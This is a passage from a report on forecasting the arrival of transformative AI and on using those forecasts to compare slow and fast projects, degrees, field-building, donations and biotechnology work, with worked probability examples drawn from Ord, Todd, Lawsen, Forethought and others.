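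If the expected report doesn't appear, the estimate should fall to about 18%, because 12 of the early futures and 56 of the late ones remain. A person who would raise the estimate to 56% after an alarming report but leave it at 30% after a reassuring one isn't treating the evidence fairly.

The factor of three depends on what the reader already knew. METR's November report surprised many people, but thezvi points out that about six weeks earlier, a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anyone who believed that estimate should have partly expected METR's finding, whatever their timeline. If the report was only 1.5 times as likely under early arrival as otherwise, 30% becomes 39%. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is another reason to use a smaller factor.

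Applying this update to the 46% in the example would count METR's report twice, because current feedback models already rely on it.

### Multiplying the chances of required steps

A different method is to list every step that has to happen and multiply their chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Their milestone was AI that does nearly all valuable work for at most $25 an hour, including the cost of training and any robot body. Each chance in the table assumes the steps above it have succeeded.

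| Required by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
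| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Seven of the ten steps are each more likely than not, but multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Even if every step had an 80% chance, the product would be only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds".

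Multiplying the chances of each step works well for drug trials, because every drug has to pass each phase and researchers know how often past drugs did. It is less reliable for events without such a record. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He put Trump's chances at about 2%, roughly the chance of tossing six heads in a row, but Trump won the nomination.

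A list can include steps that the milestone doesn't need. Doubling the pace of technological progress might take only a large number of expensive AI researchers, with people doing the physical work. That arguably doesn't require robots, labour at $25 an hour or a massive expansion of chip production. Removing those three steps raises the result from 0.4% to 9%. The example for 2031 also assumed no deliberate slowdown. Removing the steps for regulation and AI-caused delay as well gives 14%, with the remaining numbers unchanged.

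Steps may also depend on one another. Suppose ten steps each have a 60% chance. If they are independent, all ten succeed 0.6% of the time. But suppose they share a cause, such as the speed of AI research. Each step has a 95% chance if research goes fast and a 25% chance if it goes slowly. If fast and slow are equally likely, each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is 30%.

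The easiest error to miss is leaving a route off the list. If two omitted routes each had a 5% chance of reaching the milestone by 2043, they would add almost 10 percentage points to the 0.4% estimate. Even at 1% each, they would raise the total about sixfold.

### The authors' defence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of these objections. They say they kept the steps general to avoid depending on one design for AI. Their one strong assumption was that AI would run on silicon chips. They defended it with the history of six transistor improvements, which took between 12 and 40 years to go from first prototype to mass production. A replacement for silicon that was ready by 2043 would probably have to exist in a laboratory already.

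They also tried to make each chance depend on the earlier steps. They assumed that a world close to success would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, but would face more risk of war and regulation, because AI would threaten jobs and rival states. This is the right approach, though it is hard to apply consistently. Their 30% chance of derailment by war rests partly on the risk that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off most of the world's AI chips. But by that step they have already assumed a huge expansion of chip production, much of which might be outside Taiwan.

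The 16% for running costs lowers the result the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. An AI that needed that many would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run on 2023 chips. They gave equal probability to each of ten ranges for the computation an AI might need, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain's to a hundred thousand times as much, and expected chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective.

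The combinations that came out below $25 an hour added up to 16%. Combinations adding up to another 10 points came out at almost exactly $25, so a slightly higher limit would have given about 26%. The estimate of the brain's computing power matters even more. If AI needs the 10^16 operations a second that Cotra assumed, the same chip prices give a cost of about $25 an hour in 2023.

### Their steps three years later

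The paper used four unsolved problems (walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm with 302 neurons) as evidence that AI still lacked something basic. Driving has gone better than the paper's tone suggested, as Waymo's robotaxis show, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said that commercial success this decade wouldn't surprise them. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated the worm, but Kinniment and colleagues found that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a week. The worm was therefore a poor guide to progress in AI, and a 60% probability for the algorithms now looks too low.

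So does 40% for fast learning, at least for office work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared that AI chemists and lawyers might need decades of experience, gained one task at a time, and not be ready until 2073. AI has learned much of this work from large collections of text and from practice that computers can check, which resemble two of the shortcuts they suggested. It is still unclear whether AI can learn jobs that depend on physical skill or slow feedback as quickly.

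Running costs also look more favourable. Today's agents can't do most whole jobs, but programmers pay for them by subscription, at prices far below $250,000 an hour. Progress in software is weaker evidence about robots, chip factories and power plants. The chance of avoiding regulation has, if anything, fallen, now that the heads of leading AI companies support a slowdown.

A reader in late 2026 might therefore raise the algorithms to 90%, fast learning to 80%, and running costs and chip production to 60% each, while lowering the chance of avoiding derailment by regulation to 60%. Multiplying all ten steps then gives 5%, about twelve times the original figure but still below the 10% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought hard to exceed. The easier milestone in the 2031 example, with no deliberate slowdown, needs only five of the steps, which are algorithms, learning, and avoiding derailment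 by war, pandemics and depression. Multiplying those gives 43% by 2043. Most of the gap between 5% and 43% comes from which milestone the forecaster chose to date and what they assumed, so those choices come first on the list.

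## How arrival dates change the value of slow and fast projects

The graduate choosing between a one-year project and six years of training needs to know how much the chance of finishing too late should count. In the simplest model, a project has its full value if it bears fruit before transformative AI arrives, and no value otherwise. A project worth V that takes d years to pay off then has an expected value of V × S(d), where S(d) is the survival probability after d years. The slow project is the better choice when:

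value of slow project / value of fast project > S(fast delay) / S(slow delay)

In the invented distribution near the start of this report, S(1) is 90% and S(6) is 37%, so the training has to be 2.4 times as valuable as the one-year project. Economists treat any uncertain reward the same way. Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* that a reward with a 60% chance of coming is worth 60% of its full value.

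Ord used to think it was too late to write another book about the risks of AI. In his essay for Forethought, he estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and publish it, and at least another year for readers to act on it. In March 2026, he gave transformative AI a 1-in-5 chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of its value. To be as worthwhile as a project that takes effect immediately, it needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable before this discount. If METR's later findings justify raising the chance to 1 in 2, the book has to be twice as valuable as the immediate project.

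Only the years between the two payoff dates affect the comparison, because arrival before the earlier date would ruin both projects. With a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, a project that takes five years longer must be 1.3 times as valuable as the faster one to have the same expected value. At 10% it must be 1.7 times as valuable, and at 20%, 3.1 times.

How long a project can take depends on when an event would make the work useless. Regulators are unlikely to approve lab-grown eggs before the mid-2030s, so someone who wants to help write the rules for them loses almost nothing by training for six years, unless AI disrupts their plans first.

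### One year against six years

The next table compares two illustrative distributions. The short one starts from the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, and the wide one roughly follows Ord's.

| | Short | Wide | Half belief in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival probability after 1 year | 50% | 97% | 73.5% |
| Survival probability after 6 years | 15% | 77% | 46% |
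| How many times as valuable the slow project must be | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Someone who gives each distribution a 50% chance should use 1.6, not 2.3, the average of 3.3 and 1.3. For example, suppose the fast project is worth 1 and the slow one is worth 2. If the short distribution is right, the fast project has an expected value of 0.50 and the slow one 0.30, so choosing the slow project loses 0.20. If the wide distribution is right, the values are 0.97 and 1.54, so choosing the slow project gains 0.57. The possible gain is almost three times the possible loss, because under the short distribution even the fast project has a 50% chance of finishing too late. In this example, the fast project is the better choice only for someone more than 74% confident in the short distribution.

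The correct method is to average the survival probabilities before dividing. This gives more weight to distributions under which the slow project is more likely to succeed, and here the wide distribution gets 84%.

The same effect appears when a forecaster is unsure of the hazard rate. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this uncertainty makes the effective rate fall as the delay gets longer. If the rate is known to be 0.2 a year, which is about an 18% chance of arrival each year, then S(t) = e^(−0.2t), and a project that takes five years longer must always be worth 2.7 times as much. If the forecaster instead represents the rate with an exponential distribution averaging 0.2, in which low rates are more likely than high ones, then S(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t). A project that finishes in year 6 must then be worth 1.8 times as much as one that finishes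 in year 1, but a project that finishes in year 11 must be worth only 1.5 times as much as one that finishes in year 6. The multiple falls because, if AI hasn't arrived by year 6, the rate is probably low.

### Value before completion and after arrival

Career advice based on the simple rule can undervalue slow projects. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, applied the rule to a Metaculus forecast that gave AGI a 9% chance of having already arrived and a 41% chance of arriving more than six years later. Given the 91% chance that AGI had not already arrived, a six-year delay left a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay was therefore worthwhile if it made the person a little over twice as effective.

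Lawsen then questioned the rule's assumptions, since doctoral students do useful research before they finish, and work completed after AGI arrives may still be worth something. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many times as valuable the six-year project must then be.

| Assumption | Short | Wide | Half belief in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value before completion or after arrival | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
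| 30% of the slow project's value comes after three years | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| A project that finishes late keeps 30% of its value | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The skill pays off every year until arrival, in a 30-year career | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the early results need only three years without arrival. The probability of that is 27% under the short distribution and 90% under the wide one. The project's expected value is the sum of the values of its parts, each multiplied by the probability that arrival has not happened by the time that part pays off.

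In the third row, a project's expected value is V × [S(d) + k × (1 − S(d))], where k is the share of its value it keeps if it finishes late. Including this retained value matters most under the short distribution because late completion is so likely. k depends on the project and the milestone. A programming tool might be worthless once a Superhuman AI Researcher could quickly write a better one, but a trusted official might become more useful because governments would still have decisions to make.

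The last row concerns skills, which can be used repeatedly, so a skill's value is its yearly benefit multiplied by the expected number of working years before AI arrives. Suppose that under the wide distribution the survival probability averages 86% over years 2 to 6 and 43% over the next 24 years. Someone who starts work after one year can then expect 14.6 working years, compared with 10.3 for someone who trains until the end of year 6. The trained person has to be 1.4 times as useful per year to make up for the shorter working life. If the averages under the short distribution are 23% and 7%, the expected working years fall to 2.8 and 1.7, and the trained person has to be 1.7 times as useful per year.

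The two distributions give much closer answers for a skill than for a single payoff. Under the short distribution, if AI hasn't arrived by year 6, it may not arrive for a long time, and the trained person can use the skill until it does. But if everyone else would have learned the same things on the job by year 10, the trained person's advantage lasts only four years, which have to make up for five lost years, and the required ratios rise to about 3.5 and 2.7.

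Lawsen adds that a doctorate mostly replaces the least productive years of a career, when a beginner would have been learning the basics anyway. This calculation counts those years at full value, so it makes training look worse than it is.

### Leverage as a weight

So far, a completed project has been equally useful whenever AI arrives. Leverage, which is how much a unit of work changes the outcome if a given arrival date turns out to be the true one, removes that assumption. The expected value becomes:

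V × sum over arrival dates after completion of (chance of that date × leverage at that date)

Suppose arrival between years 1 and 6 has L times as much leverage as later arrival. If R is the ratio from the simple rule, the slow project must now be 1 + L × (R − 1) times as valuable as the fast one.

| Leverage if AI arrives between years 1 and 6 | Short | Wide | Half belief in each |
|---|---|---|---|
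| Half as much as later | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| The same | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Three times as much as later | 8.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Early leverage therefore matters most to people who expect early arrival. Under the wide distribution of arrival dates, a six-year project that is twice as valuable as a fast one is still the better choice, even when early leverage gives a threefold advantage.

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* gives a similar example of a student considering a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make the student 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036. With a single arrival date at the end of 2033, taking the degree and working throughout have equal value, since five years at 1.4 times the effect equal seven years of ordinary work.

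The newsletter then replaces the arrival date with a distribution of when the most important decisions about AI will be made. It uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, who put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Without the degree, the student can influence decisions worth 60 points by the end of 2036. With it, the student misses the first 15 points but has 1.4 times the effect on the other 45, for a total of 63, so getting the degree is slightly better.

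Multiplier then counts work before 2029 as having three times the leverage of work in 2029–2036. The student now scores 3 × 15 + 45, or 90, without the degree and still scores 63 with it, so the degree would have to double the student's yearly effect to be worthwhile. The threefold figure comes from a survey on a slightly different question, and the newsletter concedes that it may be completely wrong. But skipping the degree scores higher whenever early leverage is more than 1.2 times later leverage, so the newsletter's conclusion would hold even if the threefold figure were much too high.

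It is disputed whether work has more leverage if automation arrives early or late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers work to stop AI from seizing control, which is more valuable if the future it protects is likely to go well in other respects. One of its two authors estimated that this future would be 1.29 times as good if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other estimated 1.54 times. Someone who could cut the risk by 1.4 percentage points if automation came in 2027, but by only 1 point if it came in 2035, would have slightly more leverage in the early case by the first estimate and slightly less by the second. The authors say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have changed which date gave more leverage. Trying several values of L is therefore safer than relying on one.

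### When to wait for better information

Information about the date is useful only if it might change the choice of project. If the slow project is worth twice as much as the fast one, and someone thinks the short and wide distributions are equally likely, choosing the slow project has an expected value of 0.92. If they learned immediately which distribution was right, they would choose the fast project under the short one, for 0.50, and the slow project under the wide one, for 1.54. The average is 1.02, so perfect information is worth 0.10, or 11% of the expected value without it.

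Perfect information would not be worth waiting a year for. After that wait, the projects would pay off in years 2 and 7, when the survival probabilities are 35% under the short distribution and 72% under the wide one. The expected value would fall to 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from starting the slow project immediately. The longest worthwhile wait is about nine months.

Real evidence is much less reliable. Suppose a forthcoming report will point to the right distribution 75% of the time. If it points to the short one, the reader becomes 75% confident in that distribution, barely above the 74% at which the fast project becomes the better choice. So the report is worth almost nothing to this reader, even though it would change their forecast a lot.

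Learning more about the project can be more valuable than learning more about AI timelines. Suppose the slow project is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3, depending on whether the person is good at it. Learning which is true would raise the expected value from 0.92 to 1.06, a larger gain than from learning the right distribution of arrival dates. A few weeks of trial work might go far towards showing whether the person is good at the project, but Ord doubts that the uncertainty about dates will be resolved before AI begins to transform the world.

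People who can do both projects can start with the fast one. If both distributions are equally likely, doing the one-year project and then the six-year one has an expected value of 1.59, versus 1.35 in the opposite order. The fast project is much more likely to succeed if it goes first, and the slow one is delayed by only a year. People can also follow news about AI during that year without further delay.

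This is one form of Delaney's argument, in *What timelines to act on*, that people can switch from plans for early arrival to plans for late arrival more easily than the reverse. The exception is work that needs many years in sequence and can't be rushed at the end, such as building a community. An offer of a job or university place may also lapse. And some slow projects are easy to abandon. For example, a student can leave a doctorate if the evidence changes, but may struggle to get back into one.

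### Choices that don't depend on the date

With the simple rule, the fast project is the better choice under both distributions if the slow project is less than 1.26 times as valuable as the fast one, and the slow project is better under both if it is more than 3.3 times as valuable. Between those values, the choice depends on how much weight a person gives the short distribution.

| Slow project's value, if the fast one is worth 1 | Belief in the short distribution above which the fast project wins |
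|---|---|
| 1.2 | The fast project always wins |
| 1.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 2.5 | 88% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 4 | The slow project always wins |

If one person gives the short distribution a weight of 20% and another gives it 70%, they have very different expectations for 2027. But they would choose different projects only if the slow project were between about 1.4 and 1.9 times as valuable as the fast one. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

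A commenter on Lawsen's post objected that earlier expected dates should still mean fewer people doing doctorates, even if most individual decisions stay the same. The figures support this objection. If someone moves from the wide distribution to splitting their belief equally between the two distributions, the advantage they require rises from 1.3 to 1.6. This changes the decision only for people whose advantage lies between those values, but in a large community that could be many people.

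The value of the slow project is often harder to estimate than the arrival date. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, by a first-year university student, compares moving immediately into AI safety research with spending longer building skills. In the student's example, which uses numbers the student says are invented, the fast path is worth 5 if AI arrives early and 2 if it arrives later, while the slow path is worth 0 if early and 50 if later. The slow path has the higher expected value unless early arrival is more than about 91% likely. This conclusion depends mostly on the 50, because replacing it with 10 would lower the threshold to about 62%.

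In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation he co-founded, Todd similarly suggests that someone who has spent ten years reaching an influential government post might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. If the survival probability after ten years is 10% under the short distribution and 58% under the wide one, a tenfold gain beats a one-year project under both. Most people who spend ten years in government don't reach such a post, though. If one in five does and becomes ten times as useful, while the rest become twice as useful, the average gain is 3.6-fold. The expected value of the ten years is then 2.1 under the wide distribution, compared with 0.97 for the one-year project, but 0.36 under the short one, compared with 0.50.

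The best year to aim for is the one with the largest product of three things: a person's ability to help, the leverage of the work, and the chance that AI arrives that year. Todd also says that the best year is when rising ability crosses falling leverage, but the product need not be largest then.

Mowshowitz uses a stricter test in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when progress takes longer. That is sensible for a government, which can prepare for both cases at once, but too strict for one person's project. A six-year project that is four times as valuable as the alternative is the better choice even under the short distribution, though it will probably finish too late.

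## Choosing between near-term and long-term work

Survival probabilities show how much to discount a slow project, but the same hour of work can also be worth more in one year than in another. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the difference can be tenfold in either direction. He was writing about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects, but much of his reasoning applies to preparing for any new technology.

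### Ord's five timing factors

Nearsightedness is a reason to wait, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of AI was more dangerous or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might well have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

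His other four factors favour starting early. Course setting means finding out whether a group is working on the right thing, and changing direction if it isn't. For example, a movement that needs generalists but is training specialists in one risk should find this out before it has trained hundreds of specialists.

Self-improvement means gaining an ability that lasts and takes little effort to keep, for example by earning a degree or making an organisation run better. The sooner people gain such an ability, the longer they can use it.

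Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Money invested at a return of a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people to a cause can increase later labour much more, and Ord guessed that an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. But a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

Serial depth is the number of stages that have to be done one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research works the same way, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this factor because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

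His conclusion depended on having plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading researchers it was 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, he recommended spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or make the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

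The exception may have mattered more than Ord expected. Benjamin Todd told 80,000 Hours that people who moved into AI work around 2015 are now often senior in the main non-profits, safety teams and governments. Some of their early research may have targeted the wrong systems, but it put them in a position to help later, which is self-improvement in Ord's sense. Todd kept building effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money, and almost wishes he had switched then. His account is weak evidence, because people who made the same move and then left the field are easy to forget. In 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum promoted its copy of Ord's essay, one reader thought the movement had made the opposite mistake by repeatedly taking talent and money away from what made it grow.

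### If arrival is one to five years away

Work that aims to grow a resource loses the most value when time is short. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. The table shows how many times larger a resource becomes at those rates, and at a 3% return on investments.

| Years until arrival | 3% a year | 10% a year | 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
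| 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 17 | 808 |

No movement would keep growing by 25% a year for three decades, but even the middle column shows why Ord favoured growth in 2014. Over five years, the gain is at most threefold, and new recruits spend some of that time learning the work.

Self-improvement is also less valuable when time is short, because a year of training takes up a fifth of a five-year period but only a thirtieth of a 30-year one. A little planning is still worthwhile. Two months of planning at the start of a three-year period uses about 6% of the time, so it makes up for the lost time if the rest of the work becomes about 6% more effective.

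If arrival is near, nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait, because someone preparing for 2028 can study today's models and companies and expect many of them to be relevant. Serial depth limits which projects are feasible, since five one-year stages that must be done in order can't be finished in three years. Ord's order then largely reverses, and research on specific risks should come before building a movement. Someone with a wide distribution over arrival dates has reason to do both, and the balance depends partly on whether their work has more leverage if arrival is early or late.

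### Why early arrival may deserve more weight

Multiplier gives two of Ryan Greenblatt's arguments for favouring work aimed at early arrival. First, if AI arrives late, world leaders and many others will have had time to start working on the problem, so each person's contribution will matter less. Second, people can aim their work better when they know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to be involved. Ord agrees with the first argument, and says in his essay for Forethought that how neglected a problem is sometimes affects a project's value more than the chance of finishing too late does.

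A commenter on Forethought's essay adds that AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, which leaves more risk for people to remove, and that people think more clearly about near, concrete problems. The commenter also expects most work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI arrives late, but work aimed at late arrival to be less useful if AI arrives early.

These arguments can change priorities a great deal. Multiplier gives work before 2029 a weight of three and work after 2036 a weight of one-third, which raises the first period's share of total importance from 15% to 44%. Weights of 1.5 and two-thirds would raise it only to 24%. The arguments support giving early arrival extra weight, but they don't show how much.

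### Why late arrival may deserve more weight

One argument for long-term work is that most people can do little in a year or two. Todd points out that someone starting college now may not have graduated by 2029. Long-term work can also compound as people train others and institutions gain influence.

Forethought thinks the answer depends on what people are trying to change. Work to stop AI from seizing control probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. People who can start immediately have the most leverage towards the early end of that range, and funders towards the late end. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a small group from using AI to take over a country, probably has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away. Such work matters only if humanity keeps control of AI, which Forethought thinks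 is more likely when society has longer to prepare. The commenter who favours early arrival calls this the most appealing counterargument, but doesn't accept that such work should be a large part of the total or that it has more leverage later.

If transformative AI arrives late, the world would also be different by then. Ord suggests that by 2035, today's leading AI companies might have collapsed, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have led voters to demand rules that no government would consider today. Plans built around particular officials or companies would lose much of their value. Ord therefore advises people to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now, and to spend less time following daily AI news.

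Supporters of early work can reply that if the world will change so much, research for 2035 has to rely on guesses. This is a good objection to detailed plans for a particular future, but a weaker one to building up money, political influence or a group of capable people, because these can be used for whatever turns out to matter. Ord made this point in 2014, and it is the part of his analysis that holds up best when the date is uncertain.

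If people associate a movement with 2027 and the year passes uneventfully, they may also dismiss its later warnings. One reader of Ord's essay argued that *AI 2027* should have used a later year for its scenario. Another replied that it may be prudent to warn people about a serious danger that could come much sooner than they expect, even if its chance is below 50%. A speaker can avoid most of this conflict by stating the uncertainty along with the warning. Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040, which an uneventful 2027 wouldn't contradict.

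The better choice depends on the person. The arguments that near-term work is more neglected and easier to target well apply most strongly to people who already have the skills and contacts to act, and much less to someone who couldn't do useful work until 2030.

### Finishing a doctorate

A student deciding whether to leave a doctorate should count only the years that remain. If the hazard rate is 20% a year, one more year of study must make later work 1.25 times as valuable to justify the delay, and four more years must make it 2.4 times as valuable. At 5% a year, the figures are 1.05 and 1.2. Someone in their final year can therefore have a good reason to finish even if they wouldn't start the same degree today. These figures leave out the value of research done during the degree, so they somewhat overstate the improvement needed.

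*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that slow research on AI safety can be valuable even if nobody finishes it before AI becomes a capable researcher. AI could continue the work, and without that start people would have to rely more on AI's own judgement about what to study. This is a reason to record ideas, failed attempts and open questions along the way. The choice of research still matters, because a mistaken approach could send AI researchers in the wrong direction.

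### Building skills or acting now

Todd's advice depends on career stage. Young people can still become much more capable, so they should usually prepare for the technology to arrive somewhat later. People with established careers gain less from further training and can focus on the possibility that it arrives early. For instance, an official who already advises a minister would lose a rare chance to act by leaving for a two-year degree.

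There is sometimes an option between starting today and spending years in training. Qureshi (2026) summarises Todd's plan for moving into AI work within months, which starts with a short course of reading, then involves asking organisations what they need, applying widely and completing a piece of work to show employers. Todd says organisations also lack managers, accountants and communications staff, so experience from other fields can be useful immediately. The graduate deciding between a one-year project and six years of training could try this plan first. If several employers said the obstacle was the lack of a particular qualification, that would be much better evidence for the training than a general belief that more education helps.

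### Founding a field or an organisation

New fields can have very large effects, but most of the benefit comes late. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. Steady growth from two people to 10,000 in 17 years is about 65% a year, which would have produced only about 25 members after five years. A founder certain that AI would arrive within five years would have been right to do something else.

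Ord's other example is AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI. Ord didn't know what the term meant when he first met Allan Dafoe, one of the field's founders, about ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples are successes that Ord watched closely, so they show how large the gain can be but not how often people achieve it. Suppose a new field has a 10% chance of becoming 100 times as valuable as the founder's next-best option, and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is ten times that option's. A 50% chance that AI arrives too soon for the field to matter would reduce this to five times.

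A founder can also make the work's value depend less on AI arriving late. A new research group that spends its first three years raising money and designing a curriculum will have achieved little if AI arrives in that time. It could instead publish a useful report in its first year and train students alongside that work.

### Giving money now or later

A donor who waits can earn a return and may find better projects, but risks giving too late. Waiting a year is worthwhile if:

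(1 + return) × (1 − hazard rate) × improvement in opportunities > 1

With a 5% return and a 5% hazard rate, next year's projects need to be only slightly better than this year's to justify waiting. If the hazard rate is 20%, they need to be 19% better. The calculation favours giving now because it assumes money is worthless after arrival.

Forethought gives two reasons why money may be more useful later. First, it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a short time because new organisations need trained people. Second, if AI improves slowly enough, donors may be able to pay for large numbers of controllable AI researchers, which would be much quicker to hire than humans. Money saved until then could be extremely valuable, but only if such a period occurs and lasts long enough.

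The shortage of people already affects METR, which Todd says has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. At that rate, finishing them would take about four to eight years. He gives this as an example of how donations can help, but a donation would speed up the work only if METR could use it to find and train more staff. Donors should therefore ask what an organisation would do with more money before deciding when to give it.

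Some donors plan to hold shares in AI companies and give later. Forethought notes that such investments are most valuable if AI arrives early, since over a longer period the companies may lose their lead or their share prices may crash. But an early arrival also leaves the least time to spend the gains. An unsure donor could give enough now to help good organisations expand, keep the rest, and write down a rule for when to spend it, such as when AI acceleration reaches a set level.

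### Working on biotechnology when AI may come first

Some biotechnology will take so long to produce benefits that transformative AI will probably arrive first. The middle estimate is that a generation whose parents chose among embryos from lab-grown eggs will reach adulthood in 2070. A smooth curve through Ord's figures gives about a 22% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then. That chance falls to 14% if METR's findings raise the chance of arrival by early 2031 to 50%. People who work on this technology mainly so that a more intelligent generation can help manage the arrival of AI are therefore counting on AI arriving later than it probably will.

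Some slow biology may still be a good choice. AI may soon design molecules well, which reduces the long-run value of doing that work by hand today. But it can't go back and collect ten years of medical records. Long studies of patients, stored tissue samples and measures of ageing that predict later disease could become more useful once such AI arrives, because they would give it better data. Ord's argument about serial depth supports starting this kind of work early. Better-organised trials would help whether AI arrives soon or late, since human trials would otherwise delay treatments designed by AI.

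The purpose of the work also matters. A treatment that reaches patients in 2034 helps them for as long as they need it, even if AI would have found a better one in 2040. Todd recommends working to prevent pandemics, partly because faster technological progress could make engineered ones more likely. He says this work mainly needs engineers and people who can build companies, so a biologist who wants an earlier effect may not have to move into AI. He also advises people in global health to think about how AI could help them or change their field.

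### Why a group should spread its work

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by putting somewhat more work into it than its probability alone would justify, since that is when the world would be least prepared. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he compares this to a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others expect it to take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan for the first case and earthworks to divert the lava for the second. People can divide this work by skill, so the person who knows the bus drivers can work on evacuation while the engineer builds the earthworks.

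A group should divide its people between preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival, because each extra person on the same problem usually adds less than the last. Suppose every doubling of the number of people on a problem adds the same benefit, and early arrival has a 20% chance and three times the leverage of late arrival. Multiplying chance by leverage gives a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival. The best division is proportional to these weights, so 43 people out of 100 should prepare for early arrival and 57 for late arrival.

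A newcomer should look at what the others are already doing. If 70 of the 100 work on early arrival, another person would add 0.6/70 by joining them and 0.8/30 by working on late arrival, which is about three times as much. The newcomer should therefore work on late arrival unless they would be more than three times as good at work on early arrival. They don't need to split their own time 43 to 57, and doing so could leave them mediocre at both.

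Ord suspects that specialists in AI's risks are in roughly this position and underrate work that needs five years or more, though he admits that it is hard to see everything they are doing. Multiplier is not sure that the field is far from the balance its own weights imply. Another commenter on Ord's essay thinks that specialists still prepare too little for early arrival, because many study problems that research couldn't solve in time and too few try to slow AI down. A survey of what people in the field work on, and when they expect it to produce results, would help settle this. Ord thinks that governments, by contrast, give far too little attention to early arrival.

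Fear of regret can also distort how people divide their effort between near-term and long-term work. They imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made five years of work useless, and choose something quicker. Ord argues that a choice can turn out badly without having been a mistake.

Mowshowitz's test requires a project to work both if AI arrives in 2027 and if it takes longer. Few individual projects could meet it, but a group can by combining projects. For example, a government could prepare emergency powers over AI companies now while training the inspectors it would need for a treaty in the 2030s. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well, so he wants more time.

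### Study and savings for everyone else

Most people can't noticeably change how AI develops, so their personal plans shouldn't depend on when work on AI would have the most influence. A policy researcher might give the years before 2029 three times their normal weight because the research could matter more then. Someone planning a pension should use the unweighted probabilities.

When choosing what to study, Todd suggests starting from what pays well now and then asking what AI is likely to change. He advises a student who could become a consultant not to retrain as a plumber, since office jobs still pay much more and plumbers' wages could take a long time to overtake office wages. The student could instead choose office work that depends on management, relationships or messy judgements. People who were undecided between college and a trade now have a stronger reason to choose the trade,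 because complex physical work will take longer to automate.

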